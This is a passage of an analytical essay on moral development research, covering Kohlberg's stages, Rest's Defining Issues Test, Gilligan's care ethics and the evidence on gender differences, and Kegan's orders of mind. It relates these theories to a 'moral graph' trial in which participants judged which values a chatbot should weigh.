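1. Judgments are moral because of their form. They are prescriptive, which means that they tell people what they ought to do. They are impersonal, so they do not depend on who is speaking. And they are universalizable, which means that they apply to anyone in the same position.
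2. People's judgments meet these conditions more fully as they develop, and only judgments at the most mature stage meet them completely.
3. Later judgments are therefore "more moral", in this formal sense.
4. Only principles of justice can meet the conditions completely, because they are the principles by which we decide between people's competing claims.

Kohlberg also connected these conditions with psychological growth. As people's thinking develops, they distinguish things they used to treat as the same, such as what people do and what people ought to do. This makes their judgments more clearly prescriptive. They also combine their views into a consistent whole, which makes their judgments more universal.

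The philosopher William Alston, whom Crysdale quotes, objected that a judgment based on a principle of racial destiny can be just as prescriptive as one based on justice. Crysdale adds that judgments at every stage are equally prescriptive to the people who make them. A person at Stage 4 who says that everyone must obey the law means it and applies it to everybody in his social world. In her view, the number of people who count as "everybody" grows with development.

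This is a serious problem for steps 1 to 3. Counting more people may well be an improvement, and most readers will think it is. But they will think so because they believe that outsiders matter, which is a moral belief that nobody could derive from the form of a judgment alone.

### Taking every party's place in turn

Kohlberg's better answer to the believer in racial destiny was that a judgment should also be reversible, meaning that the person making it would accept it from the position of anyone it affects. He developed the idea in *The Claim to Moral Adequacy of a Highest Stage* (1973) and called the test "moral musical chairs".

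Kohlberg drew on the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* had appeared in 1971. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Because they can't favour their own position, they have to choose fairly. Kohlberg applied the same device to single decisions. We imagine ourselves in each person's place and consider what that person could claim. Then we ask whether the person would still make the claim if he didn't know whose place he would occupy.

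The Heinz dilemma involves at least three claims:

| Claim | Would the person keep it without knowing whose place he or she would have? |
|---|---|
| The druggist claims the right to hold out for his price | No. He might be the wife, and would then die for the sake of his profit |
| The wife claims the drug | Yes. She might be the druggist, but would then lose only a dose that cost $200 |
| Heinz claims the right to stay out of prison | No. He might be the wife, and would want her husband to take the risk |

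Only the wife's claim passes this test. By the same test, Heinz's theft is more than forgivable, because his own reason for not stealing the drug fails too. The principle of the believer in racial destiny also fails, unless he would accept it knowing that he might belong to the race it condemns.

The test gives a clear answer here because the story sets a life against a profit. If the druggist had promised his only dose to another dying woman, both women's lives would be at stake, and we could not decide by changing places which of them should have it.

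A harder problem is deciding whose place to consider. Druggists who expect people to steal their discoveries may stop looking for new drugs, and a patient twenty years from now may die as a result. The druggist's claim to a profit looks more respectable from that patient's place. Kohlberg could include her, but then we would need to know how theft affects research, which we can't learn by changing places. Crain notes that the solution also requires full and equal respect for everyone. If the wife counted for less than the others, they could not reach a just answer. A slave owner who changed places only with other slave owners could approve of slavery with a clear conscience.

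Kohlberg's test assumes equal respect, which is a good premise, and helps people who already accept it work out what it requires. They can use the test without knowing anything about development, and it would give the same answer about Heinz even if children understood fairness at four and lost interest in it at fifteen.

Unlike Taylor, Kohlberg measures every judgment against the same standard. His approach is closer to the kind of argument that Taylor thought would fail in a deep dispute.

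### Does the sequence support the ranking?

If people can apply the test without the stages, the twenty years of interviews must have some other role in the argument. In 1971, Kohlberg gave two accounts of that role. He denied that anyone could derive moral claims from facts about development, and said only that philosophers and psychologists should each know what the other was doing. But he also wrote that his group had "objective measures" of a more developed consciousness, and that these measures did not depend on agreement with the researcher's own convictions. Crysdale concludes that Kohlberg was unclear about whether he was defending justice with evidence or with philosophy.

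Kohlberg's measures were less independent than he suggested. He says he began his research by assuming that children everywhere develop towards morality as Western moral philosophers have understood it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in this tradition used moral theory to design the dilemmas and philosophical concepts to define the scoring categories. If a researcher defines the top stage as impartial justice, then finding that the most developed people reason about impartial justice does not show that justice is best.

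Kohlberg had a reasonable defence of starting this way. Piaget could study how children come to know things only because he had some idea of what knowledge is. A psychologist who studies how children learn arithmetic also has to know which answers are right. In *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, Kohlberg and Power say that philosophical analysis has to come before the empirical work, and that the results can then confirm, revise or enrich the initial philosophical assumptions.

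Kohlberg's interviews tested whether boys reach Stage 3 before Stage 4. Philosophers' categories do not guarantee that order, and the interviews could have shown a different one. But no order would have proved the later reasons better, just as children's progress in arithmetic does not prove that seven times eight is fifty-six. This hardly matters in arithmetic, because we can check the answer in other ways and nobody doubts it, whereas people disagree about whether justice is the highest moral principle.

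At this point in 1971, Kohlberg defended his view by writing that no philosopher had seriously tried to show that any other principle could work universally in a satisfactory way. Crysdale replies that he ignored whole traditions, including Christian moral philosophy centred on love. Even if he had been right about the philosophers, the lack of a rival theory would have been a weak reason to think that a twelve-year-old who reasons differently is reasoning worse.

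*Desarrollo moral y filosofía moral* describes how the success of Kohlberg's stage theory nevertheless led some readers to see it as indirect proof of Kantian ethics over rivals such as utilitarianism. Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who made extensive use of Kohlberg's work, objected to treating the psychological theory and the moral theory as one. A psychologist who uses a moral theory to define the stages has already assumed that the theory is valid, and so cannot offer the stages as proof of it. Habermas thought we would still have some reason to doubt a moral theory if it proved useless for describing how people actually develop.

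Habermas's complaint was about what the evidence could prove, not about psychologists' use of ideals. In *Moral development and ego identity*, he says that the concept of ego identity, the way a self is organised, is obviously offered as a universal ideal as well as a description.

By the 1980s, according to Crysdale, Kohlberg conceded that he had to defend his philosophical claims on philosophical grounds, and that evidence could complement them but not prove them. With Levine and Hewer, he now called the theory a "rational reconstruction" of how reasoning about justice develops, meaning a systematic account of an ability that people acquire. This description made its scope narrower than that of a theory of all moral thinking.

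The revised claim is much easier to defend, but it gives the interviews a smaller role. They can show that people are able to learn to reason as Kohlberg recommends, and roughly what they learn first. This is useful because an ideal that nobody could understand would be a poor guide. But anyone who calls a postconventional reason better has to argue for it on its merits, without relying on the interviews.

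### Schemas in place of stages

Rest and colleagues wanted to keep the useful parts of Kohlberg's theory and drop those the evidence did not support. They think a person has several ways of thinking at once and gradually comes to rely more on some than on others, rather than climbing a staircase one step at a time, as Kohlberg held. A teenager might judge the Heinz dilemma by what Heinz stands to lose and the next dilemma by the need for law.

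They call these ways of thinking schemas, a psychologist's term for general knowledge, built up from experience, with which we interpret new situations. They describe three:

| Schema | Kohlberg's stages | What counts as a good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Interests | 2 and 3 | What the people in the story, and those they love, stand to gain or lose |
| Maintaining Norms | 4 | Laws and roles that apply to everyone and keep society stable |
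| Postconventional | 5 and 6 | Ideals that people can share, question and justify to each other |

The first row puts Heinz's love for his wife in the same schema as his fear of prison. Rest and colleagues group them because the two kinds of reason formed a single factor in their data, and people past childhood treated both as reasons they had outgrown. This grouping will not reassure readers who already thought Kohlberg undervalued care.

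Rest and colleagues also loosened the connection with Rawls, replacing Kohlberg's definition of the highest level with one they describe as "looser, less daring, more tepid". A conservative, a libertarian and a liberal can all be postconventional if they appeal to ideals that others can examine. The definition still excludes Nietzsche, because he thought cooperation was a trick by which the weak hold down the strong, and anyone who bases moral duties on a claim to know God's will that nobody may question. Rest and colleagues use fewer levels than Kohlberg and divide them less sharply, but they say plainly that they regard the higher levels as ethically better.

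### How the Defining Issues Test works

The DIT uses six stories, including Heinz's. For each, the participant says what the person in the story should do, or that she can't decide. She then rates a list of considerations by their moral importance and ranks the four most important. For the Heinz story, the list includes whether a community's laws will be upheld and whether it's only natural for a loving husband to care so much that he'd steal.

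Rest and colleagues deliberately wrote the 72 considerations as fragments, so a participant has to fill in the rest of each argument from what she already knows. If she has the relevant schema and prefers it, the fragment will seem important. Otherwise it will seem meaningless or simplistic, and she will give it a low rating. The researchers estimate her preferred schema from the pattern of her responses. Their main score, N2, combines her rankings with how sharply her ratings distinguish between kinds of consideration.

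Kohlberg teased Rest and colleagues that their method was like alchemy, because he thought researchers could not learn much about people's reasoning without hearing them reason. They answer that people are often bad at explaining how they think. You may not be able to recall your telephone number from ten years ago but still pick it out of a list of five. They also noticed that people in Kohlberg's interviews tended to sound like Rawls, while those in Gilligan's sounded like feminists, which is a fair warning that interviewers may influence what people say about their values.

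The questionnaire finds postconventional thinking much more often than the interview does. Rest and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it may be one if people understand more than they can say. But choosing a good reason that someone else has written is easier than thinking of one, and participants may choose it just because they like how it sounds.

### What the schema evidence supports

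Rest and colleagues sorted more than 40,000 questionnaires into six types, according to which schema a person favoured and how strongly. A participant who rated all the Personal Interests items 1, all the Maintaining Norms items 3 and all the Postconventional items 5 would count as "consolidated", while someone with more mixed ratings would count as "transitional". The types followed the expected order, correlating at about 0.5 with education and 0.4 with age.

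Studies that tested the same students over time are more persuasive, since older and younger people differ in many ways besides maturity. A review covering 755 students found large gains between the first and last years of college, with an effect size of 0.80. Classes in which students discussed moral dilemmas also raised scores, with an effect size of 0.41, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. People's answers change as they study, but it is unclear whether they come to understand morality better or learn how educated people talk about it, though DIT scores do correlate with separate measures of moral comprehension.

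Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, repeated an earlier study with 234 people in three age groups, using a more representative sample of adults. They found no clear evidence that the stages came in a specific order. Snarey and Samuelson, by contrast, conclude from reviews of the research that people do move through Kohlberg's stages one at a time. Hofmann and colleagues' study is small and concerns only the DIT, so it cannot refute the interview findings, but it does suggest that the order is easier to find with some methods than with others. This result may be less of a problem for Rest and colleagues' three schemas than it would be for six stages, because the schemas make weaker claims.

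If people mix schemas, a single values card is also weak evidence of its author's general maturity. Voters can then choose one value as wiser without judging the person who wrote the other to be less mature.

Rest and colleagues also think Kohlberg's ideas are most useful for macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and relations between strangers, and less so for micromorality, which concerns how we treat the people we deal with every day. In the American trial of the moral graph, the question about the weapons that rioters carried on January 6th belongs mainly to macromorality, and the one about a child's homework mainly to micromorality. If participants relied on something like Kohlberg's stages when they decided which value was wiser, this should be easier to detect in their votes about the riot than in those about the homework.

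## Gilligan: a morality of care, and the evidence on gender

Rest and colleagues thought that Kohlberg's stages suit questions about laws and strangers better than questions about family and friends. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, made a more serious complaint. She argued that his scale ranks people who think about moral problems in terms of relationships below those who think in terms of rights, and so makes many women look less mature than they are.

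### A scale built on boys' answers

*In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985), first published as an article in 1977 and expanded into a book in 1982, starts from Kohlberg's all-male sample. In 1969, Kohlberg and a colleague reported that women typically reason at Stage 3, where people judge by kindness and by what others approve of. They called this stage "functional" for women, whose lives they described as centred on personal relationships. Gilligan offers another possible explanation for the finding. If a scale is based on how boys' thinking changes, anyone whose thinking changes differently will seem not to have developed.

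Gilligan also cited studies of stereotypes, in which people considered tact, gentleness and awareness of others' feelings desirable in a woman, but independent thinking and clear decisions necessary in an adult. A girl who grew up to fit the stereotype of a good woman would therefore get about halfway up Kohlberg's scale.

This complaint contains two easily confused claims, that women score lower than men and that care ranks lower than justice, whoever expresses it. Psychologists call attention to rights and fairness the justice orientation, and attention to needs, relationships and responsibility for others the care orientation. Gilligan's best-known example concerns the ranking of care, although readers have often taken it as evidence about girls.

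### Jake and Amy

In *Images of Relationship*, a chapter from her 1982 book, Gilligan (2005) compares how two eleven-year-olds from the same sixth-grade class answered the Heinz dilemma. Jake, one of the two, was sure Heinz should steal the drug. He said the druggist could make another thousand dollars from rich people with cancer, but Heinz could not get his wife back. Jake expected a judge to agree, since laws "have mistakes", and called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans".

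Amy thought Heinz shouldn't steal the drug, but his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that perhaps he could get a loan. If he stole the drug and went to jail, his wife might fall ill again and have nobody to get her more. Amy wanted Heinz and the druggist to keep talking. She believed that once the druggist saw what his refusal would do, he would hand over the drug and let Heinz pay later.

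Jake's answers scored as a mixture of Stages 3 and 4 on Kohlberg's scale, and Amy's as a mixture of Stages 2 and 3, a full stage lower. Gilligan thinks Amy was answering a different question. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should steal the drug or do nothing, while Amy assumed he had to do something and was working out what. As the interviewer kept repeating the questions, Amy became less sure of herself and said less, which probably lowered her score.

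A sceptic could fairly object that Amy ignored the story, since Heinz has already tried both a loan and paying later, and there would be no dilemma if talking had worked. The objection shows that Amy refused the question, but not that she reasons badly. Outside psychology interviews, looking for a third option is often sensible. Kohlberg's main complaint about Stage 3 was that its concern stops at loved ones, but Amy's went further. When the interviewer asked about a stranger with nobody to help her, Amy said that Heinz should try to save her too, though still not by stealing.

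Gilligan says she chose the pair to show how a scorer can misread an answer, not how boys and girls differ, which two children could hardly show.

### Twenty-nine women deciding about a pregnancy

Gilligan wanted to hear people reason about decisions they actually had to make. According to *An Ethic of Care* (Larrabee, 1993), a collection of papers on the debate, she had planned to study Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft, but the draft ended. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, she turned to women who were deciding whether to continue a pregnancy.

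Pregnancy and abortion counselling services referred 29 women of various ages, races and social classes to Gilligan. Some felt torn about the decision, some had had repeated abortions that worried their counsellors, and others were interested in the research. Of the 29, 21 chose abortion, four chose to have the baby, one miscarried and three remained undecided.

Gilligan asked each woman which options she was considering, the reasons for and against them, who else was involved and how the decision affected her view of herself. She then gave the women three of Kohlberg's dilemmas. When discussing their own decisions, the women kept using the words "selfish" and "responsible", and Gilligan based her account on how their use of these words changed. She described three levels, with a transition between each level and the next.

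| Step | What the woman is asking | One of Gilligan's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: survival | What do I need? | An eighteen-year-old saw no "right decision" to make. She didn't want a baby |
| First transition: from selfishness to responsibility | What would I owe a child? | A seventeen-year-old had enjoyed being pregnant because she was lonely. She came to call this selfish and decided that she ought to have an abortion, though she wanted the baby |
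| Level 2: goodness as self-sacrifice | What do others need from me? | A woman of 25 had an abortion she didn't want, for the sake of her lover and his wife. Afterwards she blamed him |
| Second transition: from goodness to truth | Do my own needs count, and am I being honest about them? | A Catholic mother with a new baby listed medical and financial reasons for an abortion, then admitted that she also didn't want to be tied down with two children |
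| Level 3: nonviolence | How can I avoid hurting anyone, myself included? | Another woman of 25 called her decision to end a life "a very heavy thing", but no longer believed that a good person always puts herself last |

The cases are vivid, and many people will recognise the trap in the middle row. But Gilligan interviewed each woman about a single decision and arranged different women's answers in an order. She did not follow the same women from one level to the next, which she says would be necessary to confirm the sequence. The psychologist Lawrence Walker, in a paper in Larrabee's collection, calls the published support for the sequence anecdotal.

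Another difficulty is that counselling may have shaped what the women said. One Catholic woman first said that she was having an abortion for her parents and because her doctor had told her to. Later she said that she simply did not want to be a mother now, and that this was not such a bad thing to say. She said she had not felt able to think so until she talked to her counsellor, Maureen. Maureen may have helped her notice something true. But if counsellors in the 1970s generally encouraged women to take responsibility for their decisions, their clients' interviews would show a move from self-sacrifice to honesty, whether or not women elsewhere develop in that direction.

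### A second ladder

In 1977 Gilligan proposed a stage theory of her own, though many people remember her as an opponent of such theories. She described a "developmental sequence" that followed the same progression as other theories of social development, "from an egocentric through a societal to a universal perspective". She also kept Kohlberg's terms preconventional, conventional and postconventional. In her view, the women moved through these levels within a different conception of morality.

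Her sequence also has most of the features of a developmental ladder. She writes that the third level "subsumes" both social conventions and individual needs, which is hierarchical integration. She calls nonviolence the most adequate guide to resolving moral conflicts, so she also ranks the last level as the best. And she describes some women as having failed to advance. One was a musician in her late twenties who had reached an "impasse" when she decided for her own survival, after her lover refused to help her raise a child.

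Gilligan argued for a larger theory of development that would include both sexes, not for abandoning Kohlberg's stages. Men who respect other people's rights would learn that leaving people alone is not enough, and women who look after others would learn that they have an equal right to care. The two lines of development would converge near the highest stages. Larrabee mentions that Gilligan later gave up stage theory for a more cyclical picture of the levels, but this change in her view of development does not follow from her criticism of Kohlberg.

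Someone who suspects that judgments of "wiser" conceal a developmental ladder can't cite Gilligan's early work as a case against ladders, because it proposes one of its own. She argued that a ladder built from one group's answers may misplace everyone else, and hers could do the same. Larrabee describes research by Carol Stack on black Americans who had moved back to the South. Stack found that the men and women shared a morality closely tied to circumstances, which resembled the care orientation but was not quite the same. Scoring them on Gilligan's levels might misplace them, as Gilligan argued Kohlberg's stages misplaced women.

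One part of Gilligan's account doesn't depend on a sequence of stages. A woman who thinks nobody should be hurt, but doesn't count herself, is making an exception she would find hard to defend. When she notices it and drops it, she corrects an omission, which Taylor would call an epistemic gain. Pete made the same kind of correction, though his exception had been in his own favour. We can call her new view wiser without knowing whether other women pass through self-sacrifice before reaching it.

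### Do women score lower?

Walker tried in 1984 to find every study that had used Kohlberg's interview and compared the sexes. He found 108 samples (a single study can contain several), with about 8,000 people in all. Only eight samples clearly favoured males. When he combined the results statistically, males scored very slightly higher, but chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 23 percent of the time.

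The few differences among children mostly favoured girls. Men did better in four of the 21 adult samples, but in several of these the men and women also led very different lives. In one American study, nearly all the men had careers in business, management or the professions, while only 6 percent of the women had jobs. In an Indian study, the men were self-employed professionals and most of the women were housewives. Kohlberg had always said that taking part in a society's institutions helps people develop, so on his theory the housewives' lower scores would reflect fewer opportunities to take part, rather than their sex.

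Walker also looked at a 1971 study of high-school students that Gilligan and Kohlberg had worked on together. Gilligan cited it as evidence that girls tend to score at Stage 3 and boys at Stage 4. Their average scores differed by 11 points on a scale where a full stage is 100 points.

Diana Baumrind, another psychologist, published a reply in 1986, which Larrabee also reprints. She had three main objections. First, few people had claimed that girls lag behind boys, so the studies of children were irrelevant, and including them made a difference among adults harder to see. Only 16 percent of the studies Walker combined were of adults. Second, his statistical test was a poor choice because it tends to miss real differences when many people have the same score, and on a scale with five or six stages nearly everyone shares a score with somebody. Third, adjusting for education can hide the difference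 in dispute. If women are less likely to go to graduate school, and graduate school raises people's scores, women will score lower in real life even if the adjustment removes the difference.

Baumrind had her own data from 303 parents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Walker had analyzed these data and found no difference between the men and the women. Baumrind used a statistical test better suited to tied scores and found that the men scored higher.

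| Typical stage | Women (158) | Men (145) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | 10% |
| 4 | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | 46% | 57% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |

Baumrind was right that the test mattered. But her figures also count against the old idea that women get stuck at Stage 3, because the sexes hardly differ there. They differ more at Stages 5 and 6, where she placed 65 percent of the men and 51 percent of the women. The gap also depended on schooling. Men scored higher among parents with at least a master's degree, and women scored higher among those with two years of college or less, though that group included only six men, too few to support much of a conclusion.

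More than half of these parents reached the postconventional level, which researchers otherwise rarely find. Baumrind had used Kohlberg's 1971 scoring manual, and scores from his original and revised manuals correlate at only 0.39, so Walker distrusted results from the older manuals. Baumrind answered that Walker would then also have to discard the older studies that found no difference, an objection that seems hard to answer.

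Walker and Baumrind were partly answering different questions. One is whether being a woman lowers a person's score. Testing this means comparing men and women with similar schooling, and the evidence for a general effect is then weak. The other is whether an employer who used the scale would end up promoting more men. Testing that means comparing men and women without adjusting for schooling, and the answer may well be yes. Neither Walker nor Baumrind found that women as a group stop at Stage 3.

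### Do women and men give different reasons?

Men and women could reach the same stage and still care about different things, so equal scores would not prove that they think alike. Sara Jaffee and Janet Shibley Hyde (2000), in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation*, combined studies that measured how much people relied on care and on justice. They found that women relied more on care (d = −0.28) and men relied more on justice (d = 0.19).

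The number d expresses the gap between two averages in units of the ordinary spread among individuals:

d = (men's average − women's average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures that spread. The minus sign means that the women's average was higher. If scores for care had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average woman would score 2.8 points above the average man. If the scores form the usual bell curve, the average woman relies on care more than about 61 percent of men do. In a randomly chosen pair of one man and one woman, the woman would rely on it more about 58 times in 100. Someone guessing people's sex from how much they talked about care would be right about 56 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The gain in DIT scores between the first and last years of college was 0.80, nearly three times as large.

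Gilligan therefore seems to have noticed something real, but the care orientation isn't exclusive to women. Jaffee and Hyde concluded that their results did not strongly support the idea that women mainly use care and men mainly use justice.

The kind of problem people are asked about also matters. In a study that Walker describes, Levine gave moral dilemmas to 300 undergraduates. Women used more Stage 3 reasoning than men when the characters were fictitious, but not when the dilemma involved the student's own mother or best friend. This complicates Gilligan's comparison of women's thoughts about their own pregnancies with the thoughts of Kohlberg's boys about Heinz, because the two groups differed in age and in how much they had at stake, as well as in sex. Gilligan admits that her study can't separate the effects of sex from those of the occasion.

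The psychologists Catherine Greeno and Eleanor Maccoby press this point in a 1986 comment that appears in Larrabee's collection. To show that women's voice is different, they say, one has to listen to men as well, because the women's words might turn out to be "simply human". Many women who read Gilligan felt that she was describing their own experience and wanted no further proof.

They also separate how people describe themselves from how they behave. In all sixteen studies that asked people to rate their own empathy, women rated themselves higher than men did. When researchers secretly watched people who had a chance to help someone, women were generally no more likely than men to help. Most of those studies involved strangers, so women may still do more for friends and family. Even so, this matters for anyone who collects values by interview, because a woman who says she attends to other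 people's feelings may be right about herself or may be repeating what people have told her about women.

### Does care rank lower?

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women take a test, and that half of each group reason from care and half from justice. The test scores all reasoning from care at Stage 3 and all reasoning from justice at Stage 5. Men and women both average Stage 4, so a reviewer correctly reports no sex difference, even though everyone who reasoned from care scored two stages below everyone who reasoned from justice.

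Walker's review could not settle Gilligan's complaint, because scorers could rank care lower even if women do not score lower than men. Testing that requires evidence about how scorers rate the reasons people give.

Gilligan reports that several women in her study took a general view of morality that Kohlberg regarded as postconventional. But he judged that none of them gave principled answers to his dilemmas. They kept asking about Heinz's circumstances and who would get hurt, instead of ranking life above property.

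Walker unintentionally supplies better evidence from the researcher Constance Holstein, who scored a group of parents with an early manual and then rescored the same data by a later method. The men's most common stage was Stage 4 both times, but the women's moved from Stage 3 to Stage 4, although their answers were the same. Walker takes this as a sign that the older sex differences came from faulty measurement. He is probably right, but if so, Gilligan was right about the older manuals. Anne Colby, who worked on the revision, said it should stop scorers from underrating women who talked about relationships, love and caring.

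The revision reduced the problem but did not remove it, because Kohlberg still defined the highest stages by justice. He argued that his theory covered only reasoning about justice, and that someone with good principles can pay close attention to circumstances. Baumrind replied that he should then have called his subject justice and kept the word "moral" for something wider. The dispute is about a word, but the word matters because a psychologist who tells a school that a pupil is morally immature is claiming more than that she is not yet good at theories of justice.

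Care might deserve the lower place. People who practise only a narrow kind of care, looking after friends and ignoring everyone else, are missing a great deal. A fair comparison, though, would be between Gilligan's third level and Kohlberg's fifth stage. At both, people recognise obligations to strangers and are willing to question what their society expects of them. Nobody can tell from interviews with boys which of the two is better.

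### What the objection means for the moral graph

The complaint about an all-male sample does not apply to the American trial of the moral graph, since about half of the 500 participants were women. Including women matters most on questions where they have experience that men lack, such as the one about abortion. It may matter less on other questions, because if the average man and the average woman rely on care almost equally, 500 men would probably have made many of the same judgments.

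The claim that women score lower has no exact counterpart either, because the graph ranks values, not people. The nearest equivalent would be if values proposed by women kept losing to values proposed by men. To check for this, a researcher would need to know the sex of each card's author and of each voter. The results in Klingefjord and colleagues' abstract and introduction pool men and women. For example, 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, which leaves about 55 who did not say so. An even split between men and women would be little cause for concern, but if all 55 were women, they would make up more than a fifth of the women who took part. The pooled figure is the same in both cases, so publishing the results by sex would be an easy improvement.

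Balancing the sample by sex does not prevent care from ranking lower. Women can vote for a value of independence over one of relationships too, and if both sexes have learned to see independence as more grown-up, a balanced sample will reproduce that view.

On the abortion question, the value that PageRank raised was "Informed Autonomy". Among participants who had had or considered an abortion, it came up more often than any other value, in about 13 of 60 conversations (22 percent).

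When Americans consider a frightened girl's question, a value about autonomy rises, which at first sight looks like what Gilligan was complaining about. She begins her article by objecting that theories of development lead "from infantile dependence to adult autonomy". She also quotes a young man whom Kohlberg scored at Stage 5, who thought morality was mainly a matter of not interfering with other people's rights.

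But Gilligan's sequence leads towards independent judgment too. At its third level, the self becomes "the arbiter of an independent judgment". One divorced woman told Gilligan that decisions had always seemed to belong to her father, her husband or her clergyman. The woman at the third level in the table wanted to be "a more self-determined person". Women like these had gone without autonomy for years, and they could want it without caring any less about other people. The value also carries some weight because it came from people who had faced the decision themselves, the kind of people Gilligan thought psychologists should have been listening to.

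The participants were also saying what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a girl who asks about abortion, not how the girl herself should decide. A chatbot that respects her autonomy leaves her free to consider her parents, her boyfriend or the child. People who put autonomy first for the chatbot have not said that she should put it first herself, just as a doctor who respects a patient's choice is not telling the patient to be selfish.

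On balance, "Informed Autonomy" answers Gilligan's complaint about whose experience counts. Whether it illustrates her complaint about care depends on which values participants judged less wise. In the paper's examples, participants thought a chatbot answering the abortion question should ask itself whether it can encourage the person to make her own choice "without imposing any other agenda", and whether it can help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Klingefjord and colleagues list the second example under right-wing abortion policies, beside the words "Authority" and "Tradition". It could belong there, but Amy might have said much the same thing, because it tells the girl to talk to somebody. If readers take advice to rely on other people as deference, a value of care will again look conventional, this time without a psychologist having scored it.

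It would not be a concern if voters chose a value of autonomy over one of obedience, and Gilligan would probably have done the same. It would be a concern if voters who had read both carefully kept choosing values of independence over values of relationship on questions where independence has no special claim. Abortion is a poor test of this because the decision concerns the girl's own body and future. The question about a ten-year-old's homework is a better test because a parent and child have to go on living together, and a child of ten is not ready to be left to his own judgment.

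## Kegan and other theories of adult development

Robert Kegan, a Harvard psychologist, argued that teenagers come to define themselves by their relationships, and that some of them, as adults, go on to choose their own principles and judge their relationships by those. He would therefore have expected some adults to prefer independence to relationships, and a vote for independence could be a vote for a later stage in his theory. His account of how people move from one stage to the next is also closer than Kohlberg's to what Klingefjord and colleagues mean by "wiser".

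### Five orders of mind

Kegan uses "subject" for whatever governs a person's thinking without their noticing, and "object" for what they can look at, question and decide about. In a subject–object shift, something that was subject becomes object. For example, a boy whose wants are subject can't ask whether he should want less. Once his wants become object, he can put one aside for a friend.

Kegan described five arrangements of subject and object, often called orders. According to *Meaning-Making Models of Development*, he avoids calling them stages, and he later named the three adult ones the socialized, self-authoring and self-transforming minds. Most of this table comes from David Chapman's summary of the theory on his website, Vividness.

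| Order | What people can examine | What governs them unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| First (small children) | Very little, since they have no clear idea of a separate self | Impulses |
| Second (older children) | Impulses | Their own short-term interests |
| Third (socialized) | Their interests | Relationships, and what others expect |
| Fourth (self-authoring) | Their relationships | A system of principles and projects |
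| Fifth (self-transforming) | Systems of principles, including their own | The activity of making sense of things |

Suppose Leo asks his old friend Ruth to recommend him for a job at her firm, and she knows he would do it badly.

At the third order, Ruth can't let Leo down without feeling like a bad person, because she sees herself as her friends see her. She also wants her manager to trust her. She can choose between them only by how strongly each of them feels, so she promises Leo a glowing reference over lunch and regrets it back at the office.

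At the fourth order, she can ask what loyalty to a friend should involve and answer for herself. She will lend Leo money and tell him the truth, but she won't mislead colleagues who rely on her judgment. She refuses to give him the reference and spends an evening helping him look for something that would suit him better. Leo may think her cold, and Chapman says that people at the third order often mistake this kind of boundary for selfishness.

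At the fifth order, Ruth can examine her own code, and she notices that it has made her dependable but rather hard to ask for help. In Leo's family, everyone finds jobs for everyone else, and she no longer assumes that his idea of loyalty is a muddled version of hers. They talk about what they owe each other, and she may still refuse the reference. *Kegan, Teach, Rao*, a forum post about the theory, reports Kegan's opinion that nobody reaches this order before forty.

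Ruth's decision doesn't reveal her order. She refuses at the fourth, may refuse at the fifth, and would refuse at the third if she were closer to her manager than to Leo.

The consultant Jennifer Garvey Berger describes a real client who had taken her definition of loyalty from a mentor decades earlier. With a coach's support, the client began to write and edit her own definition, which was more inclusive and less attached to the outcomes the mentor had valued. Two months later, the coach said he had never imagined she could change so quickly. In Kegan's terms, loyalty had clearly gone from subject to object. The coach also thought the change had transformed how she saw herself and the people who worked with her, but he was not an impartial judge, since he had helped bring it about.

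### The subject–object interview

Kegan and four colleagues set out the subject–object interview in 1988. The participant is given cards with words such as "angry", "torn" and "success", and talks about recent experiences that the words bring to mind. The interviewer keeps asking why these experiences mattered. If Ruth says she felt torn about the reference, the interviewer might ask what the worst part of refusing would have been. Someone at any of the adult orders could answer "Leo would have been hurt", so the interviewer asks what would be so bad about that. Eventually Ruth either gives a reason of her own or can't see what there is to explain. The scorer looks for the limit of what she can explain, since whatever lies beyond it is still subject. But an inarticulate person may reach that limit sooner than an eloquent one who thinks in the same way.

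On Vividness, Chapman gives rough shares for American adults in the late 1980s and early 1990s. About a third were at the third order (a few of them lower), a third were between the third and fourth, a third were consistently at the fourth, and about 5 percent were beyond it, which adds up to slightly more than 100 percent. Chapman doesn't describe the people in the studies or say how often two scorers agreed about them. If many of the people studied were graduate students, the shares would be a poor guide to the country as a whole and would support little more than the impression that many adults fall between two orders.

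Kegan, Broderick and colleagues (2001), in *Toward a New Pluralism in ABE/ESOL Classrooms*, describe their sample more clearly. They spent a year or more following 41 adults from all over the world who were studying English or basic skills in three American programmes. A brief on the study, *Toward a New Pluralism in ABE/ESOL Programs*, reports that the complexity of the learners' thinking was not closely related to how much schooling they had received. This is encouraging, because if only graduates did well, the interview might just be measuring education. But 41 people are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

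The researchers also found that a learner's way of knowing could change significantly in a short time, whereas Chapman says that moving from one order to the next takes many years. Both could be right if the learners moved only part of the way. The learners may also only have learned to talk differently. Ignelzi (2021), who applies Kegan's theory to college teaching, thinks teachers should help students move from their current way of understanding to the next. Chapman goes further and recommends praising and rewarding people when they manage to think in the new way. This may well help, but students who know which answers earn praise can give those answers before they think that way.

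### Loevinger's unfinished sentences

Jane Loevinger used a written test to study what she called ego development, roughly the framework through which people understand themselves and others. People complete sentences that begin with words such as "Rules are". Scorers compare each ending with examples in a manual and combine the results into a single stage. People at the early stages are impulsive and self-protective. They conform at the next stage, and at the later stages they can live with inner conflict and respect other people's independence. Someone who writes "Rules are there to be followed" would probably score lower than someone who adds that a rule can outlive its purpose.

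Loevinger based her first manual mainly on the answers of women and girls, yet her scale, like Kohlberg's, leads from conformity to independence. This suggests that such a scale can emerge without an all-male sample like his.

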